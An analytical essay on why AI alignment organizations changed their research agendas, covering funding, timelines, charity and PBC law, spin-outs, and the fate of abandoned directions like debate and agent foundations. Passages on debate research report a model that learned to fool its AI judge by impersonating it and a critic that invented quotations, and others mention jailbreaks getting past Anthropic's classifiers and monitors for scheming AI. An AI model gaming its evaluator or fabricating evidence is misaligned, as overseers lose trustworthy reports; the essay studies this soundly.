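An organization that wants to grow will find it easier to expand work that more people can do. MIRI's old agenda needed a rare kind of mathematician. Around the end of 2025, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* advertised for engineers to run a round of tests every couple of weeks, and for software engineers to build internal tools. Many people at ordinary technology companies have the skills to build such tools. Job advertisements are weak evidence about the supply of workers, though, because they mostly reflect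 what an employer has already decided to do.

Lower pay also makes it hard for independent groups to keep researchers. In Conjecture's early years, its median salary was probably about $150,000, compared with roughly $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic, not counting shares. Coefficient Giving now pays for higher salaries at some of the groups it supports. Resolution, the nonprofit for alignment theory, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the shares AI companies offer.

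That grant shows how far the shortage has moved from money to people. Only $108 million is guaranteed to Resolution, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and a lack of staff is the main limit on its own impact.

New money can also move scarce researchers without adding to their number. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the grant's announcement to July, a month after Resolution was established. According to Irving and colleagues' *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), its founders were Irving and two others from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Hoogland, Murfet and two others from Timaeus. Other researchers from both groups planned to join them. Timaeus kept its direction for more than two years, but its leaders are now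 taking the theory into a larger organization where it will be one of several approaches.

Researchers move between companies and independent groups in both directions. Barnes left OpenAI for ARC, Heimersheim joined Google DeepMind after leaving Apollo, and Irving worked at both companies before joining the British government. These examples cannot show which direction is more common.

The Alignment Project's first round suggests that the shortage is worst among people who can lead a team. The project offers up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline, according to UK AISI. Its first round funded some 60 projects at an average of about £450,000 each, so some people are willing to work on alignment but have not joined a specialist organization.

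### Quick feedback and an outside audience

Every organization except ARC switched to work that had faster feedback and an audience outside alignment research. Elicit's users could mark wrong answers, and MIRI could count its readers and the lawmakers who quoted its book. Apollo Research has moved closest to its audience. In November 2026, its blog (listed with *Apollo 18-Month Update*, 2024) described a four-month pilot in which six evaluators studied training, testing and internal use at OpenAI.

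The founding agendas had mostly lacked quick feedback, as MIRI found with its mathematics and Ought with its experiments. After a few years of such uncertainty, leaders will want visible results whether or not they are short of money, so a move toward quick feedback is poor evidence of what caused the change. The move can also mislead the people who make it, since a bestseller or a satisfied customer is easier to recognize than progress on the original problem.

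Companies and governments were especially eager for evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and promises to act when a model reaches some level of ability depend on someone measuring that ability. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* warned that existing tests weren't good enough for this, partly because models were already near the top score on some of them. The British and American governments had by then used tests from the 2023 call to examine new models before release, so an evaluator could see its work affect decisions within months.

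Monitoring has found users too, mostly businesses. White Circle's platform has handled more than a billion requests to AI models, and its customers include the coding company Lovable. White Circle argues that AI developers have mixed incentives to build such controls themselves. Its growth weakens one argument for Apollo's product, because investors will evidently fund monitoring unconnected to an alignment organization. Apollo can still fill a gap if it looks for deliberate deception that ordinary customers don't yet worry about.

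The investment firm Fifty Years led the first funding rounds of both Elicit, in 2023, and Apollo, in 2026. Both organizations had chosen to build a product before they announced these rounds, so the overlap is not evidence that the firm caused either change. The overlap may mean that few investors want to back a company whose charter limits its pursuit of profit. Some donors are also investors. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that Apollo Research lists among its investors, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and also makes for-profit investments.

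### Less time for slow research

An organization that believes very capable AI will arrive soon will value slow research less, even if the research is going well and has secure funding. Suppose one program needs ten years to produce something useful and another needs two. The invented figures below show each program's chance of finishing before very capable AI arrives.

| Program | If people expect AI later | If people expect AI soon |
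|---|---|---|
| Ten-year program | 60% | 20% |
| Two-year program | 95% | 80% |

The change in expectations removes two-thirds of the ten-year program's value (1 − 20/60) but only about a sixth of the two-year program's (1 − 80/95). An organization might therefore switch from the ten-year program to the two-year one even if it has had no bad results and lost no grants.

MIRI's leaders gave almost exactly this reason for their pivot. A similar concern prompted Cotra's 2023 question to Redwood's leaders about aligning AI immediately. Funders have similar concerns. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grants says his own AI timelines have shortened, and one of the foundation's teams plans specifically for AI that arrives within a few years. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy warned that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to become useful. It still wanted some of this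 work but set a high bar for conceptual research and for new "moonshots" aimed at superintelligence.

Shorter forecasts also help explain why three organizations with very different finances changed course between November 2022 and January 2024, soon after ChatGPT appeared. But Ought left its experiments more than two years before ChatGPT. Redwood's leaders thought easier methods would solve the same problems, and Conjecture's leaders thought most of their projects had achieved little. Both would have been reasons to change even if the leaders had expected to have decades left. Shorter forecasts probably hurried the decisions at Redwood and Conjecture, but they look like the main cause only at MIRI.

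The same forecasts also affected funding. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent tests began with a disagreement among experts, some of whom expected AI agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. The foundation wanted tests that could settle the disagreement. Worry about fast progress therefore made theory look too slow and also created a budget for evaluations, so the effect of forecasts is very hard to separate from the effect of funding.

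Some people who expect powerful AI soon still pursue theory. Irving and his colleagues think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they founded Resolution to do more theory, with AI systems carrying out much of the work. They argue that theory suits automation because proofs and experiments catch different mistakes, so researchers who use both can reject more false progress. In the invented example, if AI shortens the ten-year program to two years, the program's chance of finishing in time rises from 20 to 80 percent.

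This argument fails if AI systems speed up their own development much more than they speed up alignment theory, or if they produce plausible mistakes faster than people can find them. Resolution's founders concede that models still lack the judgment to choose which theorems are worth proving, and they are not confident that automation will work in time. Both Resolution and MIRI expect to have little time, so they disagree mostly about how much AI can help with theory and whether a halt is achievable.

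### How far six cases can support a conclusion

Six organizations are too few to estimate how often money causes a change of course. If the six were a random sample and money was the main cause in two of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 4 to 78 percent.

All six organizations documented their plans unusually well, so they are not a random sample. Leaders who explain themselves in public may also be more willing than most to act on bad results, which would make evidence look like a more common cause of changes of course than it is.

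Some of the organizations also had people or funders in common. Christiano suggested Redwood's first project, sat on Ought's board and founded ARC. Sharkey worked at Conjecture before he co-founded Apollo. Open Philanthropy funded every organization in the table except possibly Conjecture. A change of mind by one person or funder could therefore affect several cases.

Most of the evidence comes from the organizations themselves. Grant records and tax filings are harder to dispute, but they record the dates and amounts of payments without the reasons for a decision. The results also depend on which change is tested. If Ought's row covered the 2023 spin-out instead of the earlier move to a product, the answers about when the money came and what the new work paid would both be "contradicted".

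## Creating a new entity or changing the old one

When part of a charity's staff wants to do something new, the board has four main options: change the whole organization, run both kinds of work within it, spin out the new work, or close and give up the money. None of the six organizations closed. MIRI and Redwood changed nearly everything they did. ARC ran theory and evaluations together for about a year and a half before separating them. Ought moved from experiments to a product inside the same nonprofit, and only later transferred the product to a new company.

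### What each option costs

Suppose the fictional Harrow Institute has 20 staff in 2023. Ten are mathematicians who want to continue working on proofs about honest AI, and ten are engineers who want to build tests for false answers.

| Option | Donors' intentions | Staff | Reputation | Overhead | Founding agenda (proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the whole institute | General gifts can pay for tests, but gifts made for proofs can't | Mathematicians retrain or leave | The tests inherit Harrow's name, good or bad | About the same | Ends, unless the mathematicians find another home |
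| Run both | Donors can choose which work to support | Both groups stay and compete for managers' attention | Each group's mistakes hurt the other | Slightly higher | Survives while leaders protect its budget |
| Spin out the tests | Harrow keeps its money unless it makes a grant to the new group | Engineers leave | The new group has to earn its own | Much higher in total | Survives if enough people and money stay |
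| Close | Another charity receives what is left | Everyone looks for a job | Donors may respect the decision | Ends | Survives only if the other charity pursues it |

The old work can also leave the organization, as it did at MIRI and Apollo. MIRI considered a halfway arrangement for its agent foundations team, in which the parent acts as the departing group's fiscal sponsor. The group can then have its own leader and research plan without its own accountants. But the sponsor legally controls the donations, so the group is less independent than it looks.

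### What a charity may do with its money

The founders of a charity do not own it. California treats a charity's assets as "irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. Directors who no longer want to run the charity can dissolve it, but they must transfer its remaining assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. A board that closes a charity therefore can't normally return the money to donors, and a donor who wants unspent funds returned should put that in the grant agreement.

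California's rules matter for this field because Redwood is in Berkeley and the state's attorney general also supervises charities from elsewhere that do business or hold assets there. California calls its ordinary charities "public benefit corporations", but a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company.

Directors can get into legal trouble if a charity departs from its stated purpose, or if they raise money for one thing and spend it on something unrelated. If Harrow had raised $500,000 specifically for proofs, it could not spend that money on the engineers' tests. But its general mission, to make sure advanced AI tells people the truth, covers both projects. The attorney general's office generally stays out of disagreements over a charity's policies unless they involve a significant loss of charitable assets. The law gives a founding agenda very little protection,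 except where donors have restricted their gifts.

Donors also have little power to enforce their wishes. The guide's list of people who can sue over misused assets includes the attorney general, the charity's directors and officers, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, but not ordinary donors. A donor can get more control by restricting a gift, but a restriction that prevents agenda drift will also prevent a sensible change of direction.

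### Selling a charity's property to its own managers

In California, a charity needs the attorney general's written consent to become a company, and all its charitable assets must go to another charity. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a nonprofit corporation without stock cannot merge with a public benefit corporation. Staff who want investors can instead form a new company and have it buy what it needs from the charity, as Elicit and Apollo did.

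The risk is that the same people will be on both sides of the sale. If a director has a material financial interest in it, the other directors in California must learn all the important facts and then decide, in good faith, that:

- the charity is making the sale for its own benefit
- the terms are fair and reasonable
- the charity could not get a better deal with reasonable effort

A majority of the directors in office must approve the sale, without counting the interested director's vote. If the other directors approve it without scrutiny, all of them may be liable for the charity's losses. A charity must also give the attorney general 20 days' notice before it sells substantially all its assets, and the attorney general may ask for an independent appraisal.

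Federal tax law adds a second check on sales to insiders. According to the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*, the agency presumes that an insider paid fair market value if people without a conflict of interest approved the sale in advance, relied on data about comparable deals, and promptly recorded their reasons. The agency can still challenge the price.

If the price was too low, the insider has received an "excess benefit". An older IRS training text, *An Introduction to I.R.C. 4958 (Intermediate Sanctions)*, lists three taxes that can follow. Suppose Harrow's director buys software worth $2 million for $1.2 million. The excess benefit is $800,000, so the director owes a 25 percent tax, or $200,000, and must also repay the charity. A director who fails to repay in time owes another 200 percent, or $1.6 million. A third tax, of 10 percent, applies to board members and other managers who knowingly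 approved the deal. The IRS can also revoke the charity's tax-exempt status, instead of these taxes or in addition to them, according to its *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*.

These rules protect a charity's property much better than its research. A research group's most valuable asset is usually what its staff know, and they are free to resign and join the new company. Harrow could receive a fair price for its software and still lose everyone who understands it. Appraisers will also have few comparable sales, because few people buy unfinished research tools.

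### What a PBC owes to its stated purpose

The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They have a lot of freedom in how they do this, because a decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that cut alignment research to keep the company solvent would very probably meet that standard.

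The directors also owe no duty to the people meant to benefit. If a company's stated purpose is to protect humanity from dangerous AI, a member of the public cannot sue the board for neglecting that purpose. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue over the balancing duty. In a company valued at $100 million, as Elicit was in 2025, that means shares worth $2 million. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough even when they come to less than 2 percent. A nonprofit parent that kept a large enough stake could sue, but its donors could not.

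A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. When work moves from a charity to a PBC, the main enforcer of its purpose changes from a public official to the investors, who may be happy with a board that favors profit. Founders can write stronger protections into the charter, and Apollo's board seat for a mission director is a modest attempt at this.

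### The OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI's case shows how much more regulators can obtain if they try. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in this case all of humanity. She spent more than a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted several conditions. Under those conditions, the nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, which is much stricter than the usual duty to balance it against profit.

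Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC must also publish a report on its mission every year, and the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission or control.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit is really in charge. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year after the agreement, the critical review *OpenAI Report Card* found that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not also on the company's board. One was ARC's Paul Christiano, who had joined in September 2026.

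Elon Musk, a donor who helped start OpenAI, had less success than the regulators. He sued it in 2024, accusing it of breaking its commitment to remain a nonprofit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create such a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk has said he will appeal.

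A charity with a dozen researchers is unlikely to get nearly this much scrutiny. Regulators have little reason to spend a year on a sale worth a few million dollars, so the quality of the deal depends mostly on the directors who approve it.

### Research on separating new work from old

Researchers who study businesses have asked whether an established organization can do something radically new without damaging what it already does. O’Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, studied 35 attempts to launch breakthrough innovations, made by 15 business units in nine industries. They sorted the attempts by how the company had organized them:

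- Inside the existing departments: about a quarter succeeded.
- In teams drawn from several departments, inside the established organization but outside its management hierarchy: none succeeded.
- In independent teams without much support from senior managers: none succeeded.
- In separate units whose heads belonged to the same senior team as the heads of the old business: more than 90 percent succeeded.

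O'Reilly and Tushman called the last arrangement "ambidextrous". It gives the new work its own staff, methods and culture, while the senior team can still share money and knowledge between the two sides. Both stay within one organization, so the study does not support creating a new legal entity. The unsupported teams look a little like spin-outs, but a spin-out has its own board and funders, so the teams' failure is weak evidence about spin-outs.

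The study was small, and companies chose their own structures, so well-run companies may have been more likely both to set up a separate unit and to succeed with it. Organizational ecologists think a business suited to its present environment cannot adapt to a new one (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013). On that view, a field renews itself when old organizations close and new ones replace them. O'Reilly considers this too fatalistic and thinks the most important requirement is a leader with an "overarching vision" of why the different businesses belong together.

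MIRI's change suggests that the ecologists are at least partly wrong, since an organization of mathematicians became a campaigning one under the same leaders. But it staffed the campaign mostly with new people, which is much closer to replacing an organization than to retraining one.

The advice to separate new work applies only partly to alignment groups. A large company can give a new unit its own engineers, salespeople and accountants. In a group of 20, the new unit may have five people, and the senior team meant to connect the two sides may be one founder who is already too busy. In alignment groups, the older work also tends to be the part at risk. Companies separate new projects because the old business earns the money and managers are reluctant to disturb it, but at Ought and Conjecture the new product had the better prospect of income, so the older research needed protection.

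### Organizations that are part charity and part business

Battilana and Dorado (2010) compared two commercial lenders in Bolivia, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, that grew out of nonprofits and made small loans to poor people. BancoSol hired some people with banking experience and others with a background in social work, and the two groups fought. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and trained them in its own way of lending, which led to much less conflict.

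An alignment group would struggle to copy Los Andes because, although it can train a young engineer to care about both customers and safety, it can't easily train a recent graduate to lead research that only a few dozen people in the world understand. The comparison also covers only two lenders, so other factors could explain the difference between them.

In 2015 Battilana and three co-authors published a study of French businesses that employ the long-term unemployed. Founders' emphasis on the social mission from the start was directly associated with better social results, but also with lower productivity, which in turn hurt those results. In a closer comparison of two of these businesses, the more successful approach was to make different groups responsible for the social and commercial work and have them meet regularly to negotiate disagreements.

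Apollo's plan for separate research and product teams is similar. But a French business can count how many of its workers find regular jobs, so its managers soon notice if sales are crowding out the mission. Apollo's managers can count Watcher's customers but have no comparable number for how much safer future AI systems have become. Regular meetings between the teams will help less if only the product team has figures to report.

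### What decides whether the parent survives

After METR split off, ARC still had its theorists and a working research program. Ought had a board and a stake in the new company after Elicit split off, but hardly any staff.

Three differences seem to matter. The first is who left. ARC's theorists had never joined the evaluations team, so they continued their work. At Ought, nearly everyone already worked on the product, and the experiments on divided reasoning had ended more than three years earlier, so the spin-out was not what ended Ought's founding agenda. A board that wants the old research to survive has to act while some of the staff are still doing it.

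The two cases also differed in funding. ARC and METR could each raise their own money, whereas Ought's future depends largely on whether Elicit returns profits to its investors. Ought's stake in Elicit may eventually be worth far more than a cash payment, but Ought can't use it to pay researchers in the meantime.

Finally, ARC kept a leader who believed in its agenda, whereas Ought's chief executive went to Elicit. Christiano stayed at ARC when METR left, and the theory work was well enough established to continue while he was in government.

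ARC and Ought differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't show which one matters most. In a third case, Apollo's interpretability team left with its leader, joined a company that had money for the work, and made progress there. An agenda may therefore depend more on committed people, a leader and money than on staying in the organization founded to pursue it.

### The case against spin-outs

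California's guide advises founders to ask whether they should collaborate with an existing charity before they form another. Cost is one reason. Suppose Harrow spends $4 million a year, including $800,000 on management, accounting, legal advice and an office. If it splits into two groups with $2 million each, each group may need $600,000 for overhead. Their combined overhead would be $1.2 million, or 30 percent of spending instead of 20 percent. The extra $400,000 could have paid two researchers $200,000 each. For an organization ten times larger, the same increase would be only 1 percent of spending.

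A split also means that both groups need someone who can manage researchers and talk to funders, and Harrow may have only one such person. The mathematicians and engineers will have fewer chances to correct each other. For example, an engineer who sees that a proof depends on an unrealistic assumption is less likely to mention it to people in another organization.

A less obvious drawback of creating a new entity is that founders can avoid answering for the agenda that failed. They have a new name and a new plan, and donors will usually wait a few years before expecting results. Anyone with questions about the old research has to ask an organization that may no longer have staff. Redwood kept its name, so critics could hold its leaders responsible for both abandoned programs.

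An organization that stays in one entity may not explain its change of course either. Encultured AI changed its whole business, apparently without publishing a postmortem of its video game. But a spin-out gives boards and funders an unusually good opportunity to require a postmortem. Before a charity sells its property or a donor supports the new entity, the board or the donor can require the founders to publish what they tried, what happened and why they stopped. This would take the founders a few weeks, and it is much easier to get before the staff leave than afterward.

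## Whether others took up the abandoned research

A postmortem is most useful if somebody later works on the same problem. It can be hard to tell whether anyone has, because a new project may keep the name of an old research direction while changing its aim. Someone has fully filled a gap only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Is anyone trying to answer the question that the original organization asked?
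- Do they hold themselves to the same standard of success?
- Do they know what the original organization tried and found?

A group can do excellent work without the earlier findings, but then the first organization's effort contributed nothing to that work, and the group may repeat earlier mistakes.

| Abandoned direction | Same question | Same standard | Earlier findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition (Ought) | Partly | No | Rarely |
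| Agent foundations (MIRI) | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes |
| Highly reliable classifiers (Redwood) | Partly | No | Hardly at all |
| Full explanations of models (Redwood, Apollo) | Yes, at Goodfire | Yes, at Goodfire | Partly |

### Factored cognition: many debates, few divided arguments

In August 2022, someone asked Ought's staff online whether anybody was still researching factored cognition, apart from its use in Elicit. The first reply was "not sure". Later replies from Ought named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

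Much of the closest research since then has been about debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a less capable judge decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, the year Ought launched, so it did not grow out of Ought's experiments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the technology.

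| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement among people is real but modest, since judges who started at 41.3 percent could have reached about 50 percent by flipping a coin between the two options. Claude Sonnet 4's decline may be due to chance, but most of the AI judges gained less than people did, which is a problem for any plan in which AI models do most of the judging.

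Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their answers. When the panel members were all alike, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, a problem similar to one Wentworth had worried about in large groups. In more diverse panels, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong.

None of this answers Ought's question of whether people can judge an argument too large for any one of them. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so every judge could read the whole debate of about 600 words. Ought's judges had to decide from a few hundred characters of a much longer review.

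Google DeepMind has gone further and used debate to train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary training by AI feedback, in which a weaker model judges the answers and its approval is the reward. A model trained this way on mathematics problems soon learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, nearly all its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. The researchers then also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. This kept the judge reliable for much longer.

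Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it. Training on the true answers, which would be unavailable for the tasks that matter most, reached 77.3 percent. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The critic was not very honest. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, and when the judge was weaker, it made up quotations.

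This experiment did not divide up the judging either, because the judge read the whole exchange. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used a similar arrangement. The experiment also did not use the process supervision that Ought wanted, since the judge rewarded correct final answers whatever the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues tried having the model write its solution in numbered steps, without a critic, but this worked worse than ordinary training. This result is only weak evidence against Ought's idea, because the training did not reward individual steps.

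### Theories that assume an argument can be divided

Theorists have stayed closer to Ought's original problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents a hard question as a tree in which each question splits into *q* smaller ones, and the splitting continues for *d* levels. Someone who checked every question at the bottom would have to answer *q*^*d* of them. With ten subquestions each time and six levels, that is

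10⁶ = 1,000,000 questions.

A good debate should let the judge skip nearly all of these, because the debaters point to the few places where they disagree. In a dispute about a long computer program, for example, a person might only have to judge a claim about what one function does.

A dishonest debater can exploit this arrangement by making an argument so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the faulty step, even when they know the argument is wrong. Barnes described the problem in 2020, before her work at ARC and METR. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial remedy. One AI system divides a claim into parts, a second puts a probability on each part, and the first may then challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low.

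But these schemes need problems that divide well. The 2026 theory covers questions where a fixed procedure can combine correct answers to the parts into a correct answer to the whole. Ought was trying to find out whether ordinary arguments have this property, but its film-review results did not settle the question.

In May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) outlined a debate-based safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). A year later, some of the same researchers published *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that dividing a task helps only if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole, and that it is "an open question" how far this holds for alignment research.

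Bowkis and colleagues also think existing methods cannot properly recombine the parts when they share hidden assumptions. Suppose an observer gives even odds that an AI system is scheming, then reads ten reassuring papers. If each paper independently halves the odds, they fall to 1 in 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 percent. If all ten papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33 percent. Ought's rule of accepting a claim only when every step passes would not catch this mistake, because each paper could be sound when judged separately.

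One of the experiments they propose would test whether nonexperts, helped by a method such as debate, can judge work that normally only experts can check. Ought ran similar experiments in 2019. Sampura Research, a new nonprofit whose founders left Google DeepMind, is also studying how people and AI systems can supervise difficult work together, so more experiments may follow.

### A million steps, rediscovered

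The most striking success at dividing up reasoning came from outside the alignment field. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used small language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes

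2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to a model received only what it needed for one move. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

This could help with a weakness in Ought's method. If judges pass each sound step 90 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would raise that to about 99.86 percent. A sound 20-step argument would then survive about 97 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

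The calculation works only if most votes are right and the mistakes are independent. In Ought's experiment, judges made most of their mistakes because none of them could see the important evidence, and adding more votes would not have supplied it. If only 40 percent of the votes are right, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance of a correct result to 23 percent.

Meyerson and colleagues chose a puzzle with a known strategy and gave that strategy to the models in advance, so nobody had to work out how to divide the problem. They ask which important problems cannot be divided this way, which is close to the question Ought began with. Like Ought, they expect small, limited steps to make AI easier to audit. Yet they cite nothing on Ought or factored cognition among their 67 references. This looks like a rediscovery, and they missed at least the chance to compare their puzzle with a task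 on which dividing the work had gone badly.

### Agent foundations: the same people in a new organization

MIRI announced in June 2024 that its agent foundations team was leaving. By late 2026 several of the team's members had joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five members: himself, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Demski and Garrabrant were on the team that left MIRI.

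The new team intends to continue in the spirit of the old one. It is studying what concepts are, when one mind has good reason to trust another, and whether game theory needs better foundations. Gillen lists logical induction and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism among the results the team wants to build on. This is the clearest case of people filling a gap with knowledge of the earlier findings, because they made many of those findings themselves.

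Like MIRI's leaders, Gillen thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally considers efforts to delay superintelligence a higher priority than technical work. But he still sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will require, while MIRI's leaders preferred to put their own resources elsewhere.

A rough count shows how small the field remains:

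| Group or event | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution's agent foundations team | 5, with more hiring planned | An unpublished share of at least $108 million |
| Kosoy's group | 2 at its last funding request | About $400,000 a year |
| Agent Foundations conference, March 2026 | About 35 planned | Not comparable |
| MIRI in 2020, for comparison | Not known for this team alone | $7.7 million for the whole organization |

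Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch. At that size, a proportional share of the guaranteed $108 million would give the five-person team roughly $7–14 million over the life of the grant. MIRI's figure also covered its second research program and its administration, so it is only an upper limit on what MIRI spent on agent foundations. Funding for the subject is probably at least as plentiful as it was at MIRI, but still very few people work on it full-time.

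More researchers work on related subjects. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for the third conference in its series, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Iliad also planned a broader conference on mathematical alignment research that August, for 150 to 200 people. Dellago describes a new organization, AIXI Labs, that is studying AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. OpenAI says the Alignment Project supports work in areas such as complexity theory and game theory. Those areas overlap with agent foundations, but most research in them has other aims.

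Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, so if it withdrew, agent foundations, debate and singular learning theory could all lose support at once. Resolution hopes to find other funders, and part of its grant is for funding researchers elsewhere. Its agenda could also drift. Resolution expects some ideas from its most ambitious agendas to be useful for existing language models, and a research director who can show such a use will find it easier to justify a budget. To limit this pressure, Resolution plans to give its directors substantial control over research and hiring. Gillen has also said that his team's decision to join does not mean it endorses everything else Resolution does.

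### Reliable classifiers: a filter with a different purpose

Anthropic has built "constitutional classifiers", AI models that screen users' requests and a chatbot's answers against written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifiers stopped the great majority of attempts to get dangerous information out of its models and only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Some participants in a later public challenge got past them.

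Shlegeris has called the two projects "bizarrely similar", because Redwood also paid people to attack a classifier and then trained it on the successful attacks. He asked Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and Perez said it had not been very influential (Redwood Research). This is Shlegeris's recollection of the answer, but he had good reason to prefer a different one.

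This is probably because language models and their uses changed a great deal in three years. Redwood had trained its filter on fan fiction before ChatGPT existed, whereas Anthropic needed to protect a chatbot and could have AI models write much of the training data. Secrecy cannot explain it, because Redwood had published both its paper and its correction. A half-joking suggestion on the Redwood podcast was that both companies had used the same contractors, who might have learned how to attack classifiers on the first project. Even so, they would have carried over a skill rather than a research finding.

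The two projects also had different standards. Redwood wanted a filter that nobody could beat even once, and was willing to reject about a quarter of harmless passages. A company with paying customers can't refuse that many requests. Anthropic concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, tricks that work across a range of dangerous questions, so occasionally giving an attacker a single answer does not count as a complete failure. That standard is sensible for dangerous instructions that take many steps to follow, but it would be a poor one for the case Redwood had in mind, in which a single action could be disastrous.

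Anthropic's filters are also mainly meant to prevent misuse by people, while Redwood wanted to stop the model itself from causing a catastrophe. Greenblatt still thinks someone should work out how to train a good monitor for flagrant safety violations by AI systems, using high-quality data and making the monitor somewhat resistant to manipulation. Apollo's Watcher is one attempt at part of this. Irving told Tom Reed in an interview that he expects the leading AI companies to rely on "a lot of monitoring" in dealing with misaligned superintelligence, so there should be plenty of demand for such tools. The need for reliable filters has therefore grown, but nobody has come close to Redwood's original target.

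### Full explanations: alive in one place, replaced in another

At Goodfire, the former Apollo researchers are still trying to split a network's parameters into the mechanisms it uses. Their current method divides each parameter matrix into pieces that need much less storage than Apollo's original components. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which contains a million numbers, each piece is the product of two lists of 1,000 numbers, so only 2,000 numbers need to be stored.

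Braun and colleagues also made the test of each explanation much harder to pass. If a piece is irrelevant to an input, weakening it, alone or with any other irrelevant pieces, should not change the output. Earlier versions of the method checked random combinations, which can miss serious errors.

Suppose an explanation wrongly treats 100 pieces as irrelevant, when half of them each add 1 to the output and the other half each subtract 1. If a researcher deletes each piece with probability one-half, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 5. Deleting only the pieces that add 1 moves it by 50. The new method searches for such damaging combinations during training, and the pieces have to withstand them.

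The researchers traced how their small, four-layer language model chooses between words such as "his" and "her" and how it determines when to close a bracket. They also edited its parameters by hand and changed how it predicts emotions, which is good evidence that they understood the part they edited. But they have explained only a few behaviors this way, and a model with a trillion parameters would be about 15,000 times larger.

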